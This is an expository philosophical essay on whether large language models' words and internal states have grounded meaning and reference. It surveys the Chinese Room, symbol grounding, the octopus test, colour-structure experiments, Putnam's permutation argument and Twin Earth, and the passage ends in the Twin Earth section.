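# Whether AI systems can have grounded meaning, and what fixes the reference of their internal representations

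## What it means for a machine's words or internal states to refer

Reference is the relation between a word or internal state and the thing in the world that it is about. The word "Paris" refers to a city in France, and so does a street map of Paris. Nothing in the shape of the word's letters singles out the city, and philosophers have proposed many explanations of what does, including the way a community uses the word and the causal history behind it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, raise this old question again. They produce fluent sentences that mention Paris, but most of their information about the city comes from text that people wrote. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree over whether those sentences, and the internal states that produce them, are about Paris or only seem that way to readers.

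A map of Paris refers to the city and also shows it as being a certain way, for example with the Eiffel Tower on the left bank of the Seine. This is the map's content. The content of a representation is what it conveys or is about, and a representation is a state of a system that stands for something and can be accurate or inaccurate. A map that puts the tower on the right bank is an inaccurate map of Paris, not an accurate map of some other city.

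A thing's meaning is derived if it depends on somebody interpreting it. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, give the example of ants whose movements happen to form words in the sand. A passer-by can read a word there, but without a reader, nothing connects the ants' track to what the word names. A state has intrinsic meaning if its meaning does not depend on how outside observers interpret it. The usual example is a person's thought of Paris. Despite its name, intrinsic meaning may depend on things well outside the system, such as its surroundings or its past.

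### How a language model handles text

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Layers of arithmetic then change each vector based on the surrounding tokens, so "Paris" in a sentence about the Seine ends up with different numbers from "Paris" in a sentence about Texas. Researchers call a pattern of these numbers at some layer an internal state of the model. The model uses the final layer to compute a probability for every possible next token.

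In pre-training, the first stage, the training program compares the model's prediction of the next token with the token that actually came next. It then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that govern its arithmetic, to make the right token more probable. As this repeats over an enormous body of text, words that occur in similar contexts come to have nearby vectors. In post-training, developers turn this text predictor into an assistant by training it further on instructions paired with good responses, on people's judgements of which of two answers is better, and on tasks whose results a program can check.

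### Three thought experiments

Doubts that a machine's symbols mean anything by themselves are older than language models. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued against what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands. His example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned and storms out without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, a program of this sort can answer that he did not, although the story never says so.

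Searle imagines himself in a locked room. He knows no Chinese and can recognise the characters only by their shapes. People outside hand him batches of Chinese writing, together with rules in English that tell him which characters to give back in response to which. Unknown to him, they call the batches a script, a story and a set of questions, and they call the rules a program. In time his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that running the program cannot be enough for understanding, since he does everything that a computer running it would do. He also concludes that any meaning the computer's symbols appear to have is in the minds of the people who program and use it.

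Critics replied that the man is only part of a system, and that the system as a whole, including the rules and paper, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do every step in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Other critics proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera and limbs. Searle answered that the man could handle symbols from the camera in the same way, without knowing where they came from. He also observed that the robot's defenders had given up the claim he was attacking, because they had added causal relations with the outside world to the program.

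That observation limits what the room can show. If the argument succeeds, a program considered purely as a set of formal rules does not supply meaning. A trained language model also has a history of training and a connection, through its training text, to people who have walked around Paris. Searle thought that such additions change nothing, largely because the man in the room would understand no more than before. Externalists deny that he has to, because they hold that what a word or thought refers to depends partly on the environment or community outside the individual. They can grant that the man understands nothing and still ask what the symbols he handles are about.

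*The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) asks how a machine's symbols could have meaning of their own. By a symbol system, Harnad meant a set of arbitrary tokens that explicit rules combine according to their shapes alone, and that people can systematically interpret. He argued that this interpretation is "parasitic" on the meanings in people's heads, as the meaning of the words in a book is. He gives the example of trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. The learner looks up one string of characters and finds only more strings to look up. Harnad calls the task difficult for an adult with a first language, who can draw on that language and on knowledge of the world, as scholars did when they deciphered ancient scripts. He thinks it is impossible for a learner with no first language, whose position is closer to that of a purely symbolic machine.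 He proposed solving the problem by tying elementary symbols to categories learned through the senses.

A language model is not a symbol system in this sense, and Harnad excluded neural networks from the definition. Its vectors are not arbitrary either, because training gives words with similar uses nearby vectors. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the same difficulty still arises. The vector for "Paris" may lie close to the vectors for "Seine" and "France", but that closeness alone relates it only to other vectors.

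*Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) by Bender and Koller (2020) applies the argument directly to language models with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and message each other through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at statistics and eventually predicts B's replies with great accuracy. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It manages small talk well enough. But when A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B often said that. When a bear attacks A and she begs for a way to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus cannot offer anything useful.

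Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that a speaker can use e to convey. To understand is to recover i from e. The octopus in their story has seen many expressions but no intents, so on their view no number of messages will teach it how the two are paired. They also predicted that a sensitive enough test would expose a learner that had only form, because people always have new things to say and the learner would have to memorise infinitely many replies. The evidence at the time supported this prediction. When they gave the bear emergency to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

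The prediction has not held up well. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that current models answer questions about coconut catapults, often plausibly, and so they retell the story with an octopus that the castaways might never detect. Failure at such requests can no longer be cited as evidence that a model's words lack meaning. The argument from infinitely many replies also looks weak, because a model that generalises does not have to memorise them.

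What the new answers imply for the claim that form alone cannot teach meaning is less clear. Today's assistants only partly resemble the octopus, since developers have post-trained them on human judgements and many also take in images. Bender and Koller exempt systems whose training data contain more than form. They also concede that public Java code includes unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs, so a learner able to recognise the tests could learn part of what the code does. Moreover, an answer about how to build a catapult may sound right even if the catapult would not throw. *Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs* (2025) describes a testbed in which language models assemble throwing machines from parts such as hinges, springs and containers, and a physics simulator runs and scores each design. A model that revises its design in response to the score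 has more information than the octopus had, so even a working machine would not settle what text alone can teach.

Good answers don't settle whether a system's words refer. The octopus might describe the catapult perfectly and still be unable to pick a coconut out of a row of objects, and the quality of its description doesn't determine whether its signal "coconut" refers to coconuts. Good answers don't rebut the Chinese Room argument either, because Searle grants the machine perfect answers from the start. Nor do they rebut the dictionary argument, in which the interpretation comes from outside the system however well it performs. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) replies to the octopus argument more directly by rejecting the assumption that statistics about text are independent of the world. It holds that regularities in text alone can carry an implicit grounding.

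### Five senses of grounding

Part of the trouble is the word "grounding" itself, which researchers use for several different things. Coelho Mollo and Millière separate five.

| Sense | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing in the world it is about | The word "dog" and dogs |
| Sensorimotor | A word or concept and sensory or motor representations in the same system | "Football" and representations of kicking a ball or seeing a pitch |
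| Relational | A word and other words | "Bachelor" and "unmarried" |
| Communicative | Two speakers' interpretations of what they say to each other | A listener asks for a garbled sentence again, until both take it the same way |
| Epistemic | Words and a store of information | MYCIN, an early medical program, searches its rules on blood infections for a diagnosis |

Coelho Mollo and Millière treat referential grounding as basic because the other four kinds connect representations only to other representations. Linking "football" to a stored image of a pitch leaves unexplained how the image is about pitches. The entries in MYCIN's rule base must be connected to actual infections before they can connect anything else to them, and two speakers who settle on a shared interpretation rely on meanings that each already had. They allow one exception. The word "and" doesn't refer to a thing in the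 world, such as a city or an animal, and its meaning is arguably just the inferences it permits, so relations among representations may be all it needs.

The argument seems right as far as it goes, although it overstates the disagreement with Harnad. His sensory representations already included a causal path from the horse to the eye. Coelho Mollo and Millière can fairly reply that this path, rather than the link between word and image, grounds the word, but that reply only concerns which part of his proposal matters. Referential grounding in this sense names whatever connects a representation to the thing in the world it is about, without yet specifying what that is.

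### Two demands on any account

An account of reference must allow for misrepresentation, in which a representation is wrong about what it represents. For example, cells in the primary visual cortex that respond to edges may also respond to the Kanizsa triangle, a figure in which people see edges that are not there. Coelho Mollo and Millière write that the cells then misrepresent. The simplest proposal, that a state refers to whatever reliably causes it, does not explain such errors. Smoke carries information about fire in this way, but smoke produced by something else is not an error about fire. Similarly, if some internal state leads a language model to place the Louvre in Lyon, an account of reference has to explain why this state is false of the Louvre instead of true of something else. Teleosemantics, the family of theories on which a state's content depends on what selection or training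 shaped it to do, owes much of its appeal to the need to explain misrepresentation.

An account of reference must also explain why an internal state refers to one thing rather than another. A state that becomes active whenever a model processes sentences about Paris correlates equally well with the city, the word "Paris" and talk of the French capital. Form alone doesn't determine which of these is the referent. *Searle*, a set of lecture notes from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville, argues that syntax cannot suffice for meaning because the same syntactic system admits infinitely many interpretations.

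The demands are connected. Suppose the state sometimes also becomes active for sentences about Paris, Texas. We could count these occasions as errors about the French capital, or we could say that the state means "either Paris" and was right every time. Unless something rules out the wider reading, we can explain away any error in the same way. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the traditional metaphysical concern with determinacy is misguided, because they regard theories of content as scientific explanations. They may be right about many borderline cases, but the choice between the city and the word "Paris" matters for a language model, because the dispute is over whether the model's states are about anything besides text.

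### Reference, understanding and consciousness

Neither demand includes understanding or consciousness. The edge-detecting cells represent edges without any outside interpreter, though nobody supposes that a cell understands what an edge is. Coelho Mollo and Millière write in a later post on the Brains Blog that having internal states with content does not entail having a mind, understanding language or being conscious. The Chinese Room thought experiment is primarily about whether the man understands, and the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment lacks access to communicative intents. Concluding from either that no internal state refers requires a further argument.

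Searle would have resisted separating reference from consciousness. In a 2010 restatement of his argument, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he concludes that running a program is not by itself sufficient for "consciousness or intentionality", where "intentionality" means aboutness. If reference required consciousness, a machine without experience could not refer, whatever its training. But the Chinese room argument does not show that reference requires consciousness, so that claim would need separate support.

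### Five positions

Søgaard's *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (2025) sorts the literature into five positions, using a distinction between inferential semantics (relations between pieces of text) and referential semantics (relations between text and the world). In his classification, the first position, held by Searle and by Bender and Koller, denies language models both. The second, held by Piantadosi and Hill, grants them only inferential semantics. The third, held by Pavlick and by Søgaard in earlier work, adds reference on the ground that the structure of a model's representations matches the structure of what they represent. The fourth, held by Cappelen and Dever and by Mandelkern and Linzen, bases reference instead on the chains of communication that connect a model with human speakers. The fifth, held by Butlin and by Coelho Mollo and Millière, reserves reference for chatbots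 that have learned from human feedback. Søgaard objects to the fifth that post-training might happen to leave a model's parameters unchanged, in which case only one of two identical models would refer. But this position fits Coelho Mollo and Millière only loosely, since the final version of their paper argues that pre-training alone may be enough in limited domains. Søgaard ends with a sixth position that combines internal structure, which he thinks suits colour words, with communicative chains, which suit proper names. For internal structure, he claims evidence only of "weak" reference, a match with other representations of the world such as images, which by Coelho Mollo and Millière's standards is still a link between one representation and another.

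## Relations among words and their match with the structure of the world

Training on text gives a language model many relations among words. On one view, these relations make up most of what a word means. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) defends this view, called conceptual role theory, for people as well as machines. A word's conceptual role is the pattern of inferences and associations that links it to other words and concepts. Understanding "postage stamp", for example, roughly means knowing that people pay for stamps and attach them to letters so that the post office will deliver them.

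Piantadosi and Hill start with expressions that have meaning without referring to anything. "Justice" and "wit" don't refer to objects, and no aphid-sized accordion exists, but people understand all three. Stamps do exist, but examples of them don't determine what the word means. A country could issue stamps made of clear glass, or stamps larger than a house for very large packages. A speaker who had never imagined such things would still recognise them as stamps from what they are used for. The roles of words also change together. When credit cards became a form of payment, everyone could tell that they could be used to buy stamps. Similarly, the equation f = ma relates force, mass and acceleration to one another without quite defining them. Most people who use it can say little about what mass ultimately is.

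Text can teach such roles, on this view, because people's concepts shaped the text. Piantadosi and Hill compare the learner to a physicist who infers a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which gravity produced. They also point to AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its training data contained no zinc ions, yet the network often infers where one belongs and arranges the surrounding parts of the protein correctly. They argue that whether predicting words does something similar for concepts depends on how a model's internal states relate to one another, so examining only the training data or objective can't settle the question.

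These examples make a good case that reference isn't the whole of meaning. They don't show that "Paris" has no referent, or that a model's word for it needs none. Piantadosi and Hill accept this, and treat reference as an optional part of a word's role that matters for some words and not others. But they also claim that the right relationships let a person determine what a word refers to. This is a much stronger claim, since a network of related words might fit more than one set of things. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises a different objection, that even a theory built on inference needs some interaction with the world. Someone who has mastered "this is a cat" can say the sentence on seeing a cat, and can do something about the cat on hearing the sentence.

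The philosopher Diego Marconi, in *Lexical Competence* (1997), distinguished two abilities that a person who knows a word usually has. Inferential competence is the ability to relate the word to other words, such as concluding that whoever bought a car bought a vehicle. Referential competence is the ability to apply the word to things, such as naming the car in a photograph. Bender and Koller's octopus has inferential competence with "coconut" but no referential competence. Neither ability is the same as reference. A person who can't tell a photograph of Rouen from one of Troyes can still talk about Rouen, so a system's failure to match words to things doesn't by itself show that its words lack referents.

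### How many words a dictionary cannot teach

Harnad's dictionary example leaves open how many words a learner would need to know already. Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014), in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, worked out the number for four English dictionaries. They treated each dictionary as a graph, with an arrow from every defining word to the word it defines. If a dictionary defines "big" as "not small" and "small" as "not big", the definitions form a circle, and a reader who knows neither word can't learn them from the dictionary alone. Learning either one some other way breaks the circle. A set of known words is enough to learn the rest if and only if it includes at least one word from every circle of definitions.

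Every complete dictionary contains a circle of definitions. If you start from any word and keep moving from each word to one in its definition, you will eventually return to a word you have already visited, because the dictionary is finite. At least one word must therefore be learned some way other than from definitions.

To find the smallest sufficient set, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues first removed words that weren't used to define any other word, such as "giant", and repeated this until there were none left to remove. They call the remaining words the Kernel. Finding the smallest set inside the Kernel is much harder, because the running time of every known method can grow exponentially with the size of the graph. They found exact answers for two smaller dictionaries and nearly minimal sets for two larger ones.

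| Dictionary | Words counted | Kernel | Smallest sufficient set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 (near-minimal) |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 (near-minimal) |

The smallest sets contain between 1.3 and 1.5 per cent of the words counted. That is a few hundred words, far fewer than the 2,000 common words with which the editors of the Cambridge and Longman dictionaries meant to define everything, though they sometimes used words outside that vocabulary. Each dictionary has a vast number of different smallest sets, so the graphs don't identify a single list of basic words. Harnad's *Language Writ Large* (2024) applies the idea to language models, suggesting that such a set might be a foundation that must be grounded before the rest of the language can be.

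The figures rest on heavy simplifications. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues ignored word order and small words such as "not" and "if", and counted only the first meaning of each word. They claim that a few hundred grounded words would suffice in principle, though not necessarily in practice, since real definitions are approximate. Goulet, Blondin Massé and Abdenbi (2025), in *Approaching the Source of Symbol Grounding with Confluent Reductions*, tried to handle multiple meanings by translating the definitions in eight dictionaries into a notation that gives each sense of a word its own label. This only partly worked, because different words often received the same label. They had to discard many definitions and return to using first meanings, and they have not yet extracted smallest sets from the new graphs.

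One result from Goulet and colleagues raises a difficulty for Harnad's proposal to ground elementary words through the senses. As they reduced the new graphs, the concepts that remained were ones that people learn young, as one might expect, but they were also more abstract. An abstract word such as "belief" is harder to teach by pointing than a word such as "banana". If the words most essential to a dictionary are often abstract, a camera and a set of labelled objects may not be enough to ground them.

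### Colours in text and colours on a chart

A language model learns from far more than definitions, and the relations it learns among words might be rich enough to resemble relations among the things themselves. Colour is a convenient test because scientists have measured how much colours differ in appearance to people. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) uses 330 colour chips, each with 51 one-word names from speakers of American English. It locates the chips in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space where the distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look. It then compares the positions of the 18 most common colour terms with those terms' vectors in several language models of the time.

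Their main test uses only relations. For every pair of terms, they computed how similar the two vectors are and how similar the two colours are. They then compared the two rankings of pairs with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the rankings agree completely and around 0 if they are unrelated. The best layer of BERT scored 0.26 and the best layer of ELECTRA 0.25. When they shuffled the colours, the correlation was no longer statistically significant. But fastText, a simpler system that gives each word one fixed vector, scored 0.23, and a count of which words occur within three words of each colour term scored 0.17.

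Abdou and colleagues also fitted a linear map from the vectors to positions in colour space. To control for memorisation, they subtracted the map's success on shuffled colours from its success on the real ones. By this measure BERT reached 0.76 and ELECTRA 0.78, against 0.70 to 0.72 for the simpler methods. So text carries information about how colours look, and plain counting recovers much of it. The rankings agreed only coarsely, however. "Violet" was correctly close to "purple" and "lavender" and far from "olive" and "black", but the researchers found no consistent agreement about finer orderings within such clusters.

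The match is worse for less ordinary colour names. In *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs* (2023), Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idobro used 953,522 names that people had submitted to a website, including "mysterious skyscape" and "mathematically perfect purple". Alignment with colour space was low overall and fell as the names became more subjective. The same models did surprisingly well at comparing colours in words. They were given nine completed comparisons and a tenth with a missing word, such as "darker" in "rotten meat red is darker than ripe red pepper", and often ranked the right word first out of 81. In Marconi's terms, the models had strong inferential competence but mapped names to colours poorly.

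Newer models do much better on ordinary colours. Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, had 426 people with typical colour vision rate the difference between pairs drawn from 93 colours. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for the same ratings, giving each colour as a code that states its amounts of red, green and blue. An algorithm then had to work out which of the model's colours corresponded to which of the people's colours from the ratings alone, without any labels. It looked for the pairing T that minimises

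Σ (D_ik − D′_jl)² T_ij T_kl,

where D_ik is how different colours i and k look to people, D′_jl is how different the model rates colours j and l, and T_ij is the weight given to pairing i with j. A good pairing makes the distances on the two sides agree.

The algorithm paired 91.4 per cent of the colours correctly for GPT-4 and 11.8 per cent for GPT-3.5, against 1.08 per cent by chance. GPT-4 can't have just compared the amounts of red, green and blue in the codes, because a baseline that did so matched only 5.4 per cent. Distances in the LAB colour space matched 4.3 per cent, even though they correlated with people's ratings almost as well as GPT-4's ratings did (0.71 against 0.77). A high correlation can therefore coexist with a failure to match most individual items, and this caution also applies to the correlations reported by Abdou and colleagues. It is also uncertain how much of GPT-4's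 result is due to text, since the comparison with GPT-3.5 was partly meant to explore the effect of visual input.

Kawakita and colleagues also tested 257 people with red-green colour blindness. The algorithm matched their ratings to those of the other participants with only 7.5 per cent accuracy. Presumably both groups refer to the same colour when they talk about red paint. If so, two speakers can refer to the same thing without a close match in structure, and a machine's failure on such a test wouldn't show that its colour words refer to nothing.

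### Places, pictures and convergence

Text also reflects geography, since neighbouring towns turn up in the same sentences. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (Gatti et al., 2022) cites evidence that counts of which words occur together can recover some properties of maps. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for such maps inside large language models, in work that Søgaard cites in support of his position. They trained probes, simple models that read a property out of a network's internal activations, to recover the coordinates of places and the dates of people and events. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it. Showing that requires a further step, such as changing the activations and observing the output, as researchers have done with Othello-GPT, a model trained on moves from the board game Othello.

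Søgaard also describes an experiment in which he, Jiaang Li and Yova Kementchedjhieva compared the vectors of language models with those of computer vision models. The two kinds of model had different architectures, training data and tasks. Even so, the arrangement of words in the language models was similar enough to the arrangement of images in the vision models that a mapping fitted to very few examples could connect the two. Such a mapping can be used to go from a picture to a word for what it shows. Søgaard reports the same tendency for models of different languages, for databases of facts and for recordings of brain activity, and he thinks the match improves as language models get bigger and better.

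Huh and colleagues (2024) generalized such observations into the Platonic representation hypothesis, according to which different models are converging on a shared representation of the reality behind their data. Jha and colleagues (2025) used the similarity between models to convert one model's text vectors into another's without training on matched pairs. The convergence seems real, but human habits could also explain it. People chose what to photograph and what to write about, and they described it in the terms that interest people. Models that learn from photographs and text could agree because the same habits shaped both. Søgaard comes close to granting this when he describes what the models share as a representation of the world "for us".

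A model also may not have one stable structure for the world to match. *Conceptual coherence for concrete categories*, a post on the Alignment Forum, discusses a 2023 study by Siddharth Suresh and colleagues, who concluded that conceptual structure coheres in people but not in large language models. One broad group of items in the study was tools, and the other was reptiles and amphibians. The study is older than the strongest current models, so it may have little bearing on them. Still, if the similarities among a model's concepts shift with the task, a good match on one task is weaker evidence that the model has a single structure.

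### Three towns and six readings

The mathematician Max Newman argued in 1928 that we would learn very little even from a perfect match in structure. He was criticising Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. Newman pointed out that any collection of things has every structure that its size allows, provided that we may choose the relation. For example, any three objects form a line if all we require is that some relation puts them in order. Hilary Putnam later turned a similar point into an argument about reference, most famously in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981).

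For example, Troyes, Paris and Rouen are three towns on the Seine, in order from upstream to downstream. A learner has only the sentences "Troyes is upstream of Paris", "Paris is upstream of Rouen" and "Troyes is upstream of Rouen", and must work out what the names and the phrase "upstream of" stand for. There are six ways to assign the three names to the three towns, and for each assignment some relation between the towns makes all three sentences true.

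| "Troyes" refers to | "Paris" refers to | "Rouen" refers to | "Upstream of" then means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troyes | Paris | Rouen | upstream of |
| Rouen | Paris | Troyes | downstream of |
| Paris | Rouen | Troyes | has more inhabitants than |
| Troyes | Rouen | Paris | has fewer inhabitants than |
| Paris | Troyes | Rouen | a bare list of pairs: Paris–Troyes, Troyes–Rouen, Paris–Rouen |
| Rouen | Troyes | Paris | the same list with each pair reversed |

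In the third row, for example, "Troyes is upstream of Paris" means that Paris has more inhabitants than Rouen, which is true. None of the three sentences is evidence against this reading.

The trick works for any number of objects and sentences. Let an interpretation I assign an object to each name and a set of pairs of objects to each relation word. Take any permutation π, that is, any way of swapping the objects around, and build a new interpretation I′ as follows:

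- I′(a) = π(I(a)) for each name a
- I′(R) = {(π(x), π(y)) : (x, y) ∈ I(R)} for each relation word R

The pair (I(a), I(b)) is in I(R) exactly when the pair (I′(a), I′(b)) is in I′(R), so "a R b" is true under one interpretation exactly when it is true under the other. The same holds for longer sentences built with "not", "and" and "every", because their truth depends on the truth of simpler ones. A world of n objects allows n! such interpretations, and more text doesn't reduce that number, since each new relation word can be reinterpreted in the same way. Even adding the sentence "'Paris' refers to Paris" wouldn't reduce it, because "refers to" is another relation word that the learner can reinterpret along with the rest.

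Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, ran an experiment very like this relabelling. They gave language models prompts containing a few worked examples from a domain, then tested them on words left out of the examples. In the colour domain, a prompt paired colour codes with names, mostly of shades of red, and the test items were shades of blue. Other prompts showed small grids of 0s with a single 1, and the model had to name the position of the 1, such as "left" or "northeast". They repeated the tests in rotated worlds, where the code for red might go with the name of another colour but the relations between colours stayed the same, and in random worlds, which scrambled those relations. The scores below are the share of GPT-3's first answers that were correct for words not in the examples.

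| Domain | True world | Rotated worlds | Random world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial terms | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Compass directions | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Colours | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

The scores are low even though the scoring rule is generous, accepting "red" where the colour is "deep tuscan red". The smaller GPT-2 models mostly did little better than guessing. The comparison between columns matters more than the size of the scores. Patel and Pavlick introduced the rotated worlds to check that GPT-3 wasn't reproducing colour tables from its training data, and its nearly equal scores in the true and rotated worlds suggest that it wasn't. The result also illustrates Putnam's point, because GPT-3's relations among colour words fitted the false worlds about as well as the true one, and the examples in the prompt determined which world it used.

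It also shows, as the dictionary graphs do, that a few fixed points can rule out many readings once the relations are in place. In the town example, fixing "Troyes" to Troyes leaves two of the six readings, and fixing "Paris" too leaves one. But the fixed points in the experiment were also text. A colour code is a string of digits, so by Coelho Mollo and Millière's standard, linking "red" to it connects one representation to another.

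### Ways of ruling out the wrong readings

One reply is that real structure is too asymmetrical to allow many good matches. The example of the towns supports this if we hold the relation fixed. If "upstream of" has its usual meaning, only the first row of the table fits the text. If the text had said only which towns are next to each other on the river, two rows would fit, because Troyes and Rouen could change places. The experiment with 93 colours shows how much an irregular structure can narrow the possible matches. There are about 10¹⁴⁴ ways to pair the two sets of colours, and the algorithm found one that was more than 90 per cent right without using any labels.

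This answers part of Newman's objection. He showed that a match is trivial if any relation will do. A match with a relation that researchers specify beforehand isn't trivial and can fail, as the match with LAB distances did. Søgaard makes the same point about language models. Their vectors have a fixed measure of similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, so only some pairings preserve it. He adds that a world model, as he defines it, must use relations that people can interpret.

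However, even once the cosine is fixed, something must determine which relation in the world it corresponds to. In the experiments, the researchers did that. Kawakita and colleagues had their algorithm compare ratings of difference with other ratings of difference. Abdou and colleagues chose CIELAB and a formula for how quickly similarity falls off with distance. These choices were sensible, but a model's states would have intrinsic meaning only if the correct relation did not depend on researchers' choices. Requiring relations that people can interpret has the same drawback, because meaning would again depend on an interpreter.

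In "Putnam's Paradox" (1984), David Lewis argued that, other things being equal, words refer to the more natural of the candidate properties and relations. The more natural ones mark real similarities and differences among things. Being upstream of something is a fairly natural relation, while the bare lists in the last two rows of the table are not. Putnam might object that a theory of naturalness is just more text to reinterpret. Lewis replied that the constraint only has to hold in the world, whether or not the words state it.

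In the town example, naturalness alone rules out only two of the six readings. It rules out more as the text gets richer. Suppose the learner also reads that Paris has more inhabitants than Rouen, and Rouen more than Troyes. Both phrases must now stand for natural relations. The second and third rows fail because they turn "has more inhabitants than" into a bare list. The fourth row survives. In that reading, "upstream of" means "has fewer inhabitants than", "has more inhabitants than" means "downstream of", and every sentence is still true. A few more facts about the towns would probably rule it out. Lewis's appeal to naturalness and the appeal to rich structure therefore need each other, because naturalness limits which relations the words can stand for, and richer text then reduces the number of natural alternatives.

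Fit and naturalness together may not settle whether a language model's states are about things or about the words for them. The model's vectors reflect which words occur near which other words, and that is also a real relation among real things, namely strings of text. A map of France drawn from a model's activations is approximate, whereas the statistics of its training text produced those activations. Judged by fit and naturalness alone, interpreting the states as being about the word "Paris" looks at least as good as interpreting them as being about the city. Lewis's proposal was meant to explain how people's words refer, and people also deal with cities in many ways that don't involve words.

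Søgaard bases a different argument for reference on systems that learn to translate without examples of translated sentences. Researchers train one set of vectors on English text and another on German text. They then train a network to move the English vectors into the German space, until a second network can't distinguish the moved vectors from real German ones. If the two spaces have similar shapes, "dog" lands near "Hund", and the nearest neighbours form a rough dictionary that can be used to build a translation system. Søgaard argues that this would not be possible if the models had learned only syntax, or only relations between pieces of text, so they must have learned something more.

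It's not clear why that should follow. English and German speakers live in much the same world and make many of the same inferences about dogs, so the inferential structures of the two languages should resemble each other whether or not either model refers to dogs. Piantadosi and Hill cite the same kind of result as evidence for conceptual roles without reference. The relabelling argument also applies. If we reinterpret both the English and French names of the three towns according to the third row of the table, every English name still matches the correct French one. Translation between the two languages can therefore be perfect even if the names in both refer to the wrong towns.

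This criticism is somewhat weakened because Søgaard claims evidence only for weak reference, not for what he calls strong reference, a relation to the world itself. The cross-modal results support this weaker claim but leave open whether weak reference counts as reference at all. Søgaard's best answer borrows the philosopher Nicholas Shea's condition that the correspondence must explain why the system succeeds at what it does. He cites studies in which language models perform better the more closely their structure matches that of other languages or of knowledge bases. This addition is promising, but it makes reference depend on what the structure does for the system, not on structure alone.

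### What form alone can teach in principle

A learner that can't find out what expressions refer to might still find out which of them mean the same thing. Merrill and colleagues (2021) asked when this is possible, and proved one positive and one negative result. Their learner can't see what any expression stands for, but it has access to assertions, which show whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. Unit tests in computer code work this way. A line asserting that f(2) equals 4 relates two expressions without showing the learner the number they stand for. The learner's aim is to represent each expression so that it can tell from the representations whether any two expressions are equivalent.

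The favourable result requires that every expression have the same value in every context, as "2 + 2" does in arithmetic. The learner can then use a simple procedure to choose a representative for each expression. It goes through all possible expressions in a fixed order and picks the first one that the assertions show to be equal to the expression it wants to represent. "2 + 2" and "3 + 1" get the same representative, so the learner can tell whether any two expressions are equivalent by comparing their representatives. The procedure may take very long, but it always finishes because it eventually reaches the expression itself.

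The unfavourable result concerns languages in which an expression's value can change with its context, as a variable's does in a program. Merrill and colleagues proved that for some classes of such languages no algorithm can succeed. The learner must settle on a representation after a finite number of checks, but two expressions may agree in every context it has checked and differ in one it has not. Ordinary language has many expressions whose value depends on context, including "she", "here" and "Paris" when the speaker might mean the one in Texas.

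This is a limit on exact success in the worst case. A language model only needs to be right most of the time, about the contexts that people write in, so the theorem doesn't imply that it will do badly. The favourable theorem doesn't bring the learner any closer to reference either, because a learner that met its conditions would know that "Paris" and "the largest town on the Seine" pick out the same thing, which is true on all six readings of the towns.

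## The physical environment as what fixes reference

The six readings of the three towns on the Seine leave out how the sentences came to be written. People who had been to Paris, or had read others who had, wrote the sentences containing "Paris" in response to that town, not Rouen. Externalists think this causal connection with the surroundings can settle what the structure of a text leaves open. Putnam didn't accept this as an answer to his relabelling argument, because a learner could reinterpret the word "causes" too. But Lewis's reply also applies here, because the causal connection only has to exist, not be stated. Putnam himself had given externalism its best-known argument a few years earlier.

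### Twin Earth

Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, imagines Twin Earth, a planet almost exactly like Earth, where people even speak English. The liquid they call "water" has a long and complicated chemical formula, which Putnam abbreviates to XYZ, instead of H₂O. XYZ tastes like water, quenches thirst, falls as rain and fills the lakes. Visitors from Earth would at first assume that "water" meant the same in both places. After some chemistry, they would report that on Twin Earth the word means XYZ, and visitors from Twin Earth would report that on Earth it means H₂O.

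Putnam then moves the story back to 1750, when nobody on either planet knew the chemistry. Oscar₁ lives on Earth and Oscar₂ on Twin Earth. They have the same appearance, feelings and interior monologue, and whatever Oscar₁ believes about water, Oscar₂ believes about the stuff he calls "water". Putnam holds that Oscar₁'s word nevertheless referred to H₂O and Oscar₂'s to XYZ, just as the same words did two centuries later. If he is right, what is in a speaker's head can't by itself determine what the speaker's words refer to.

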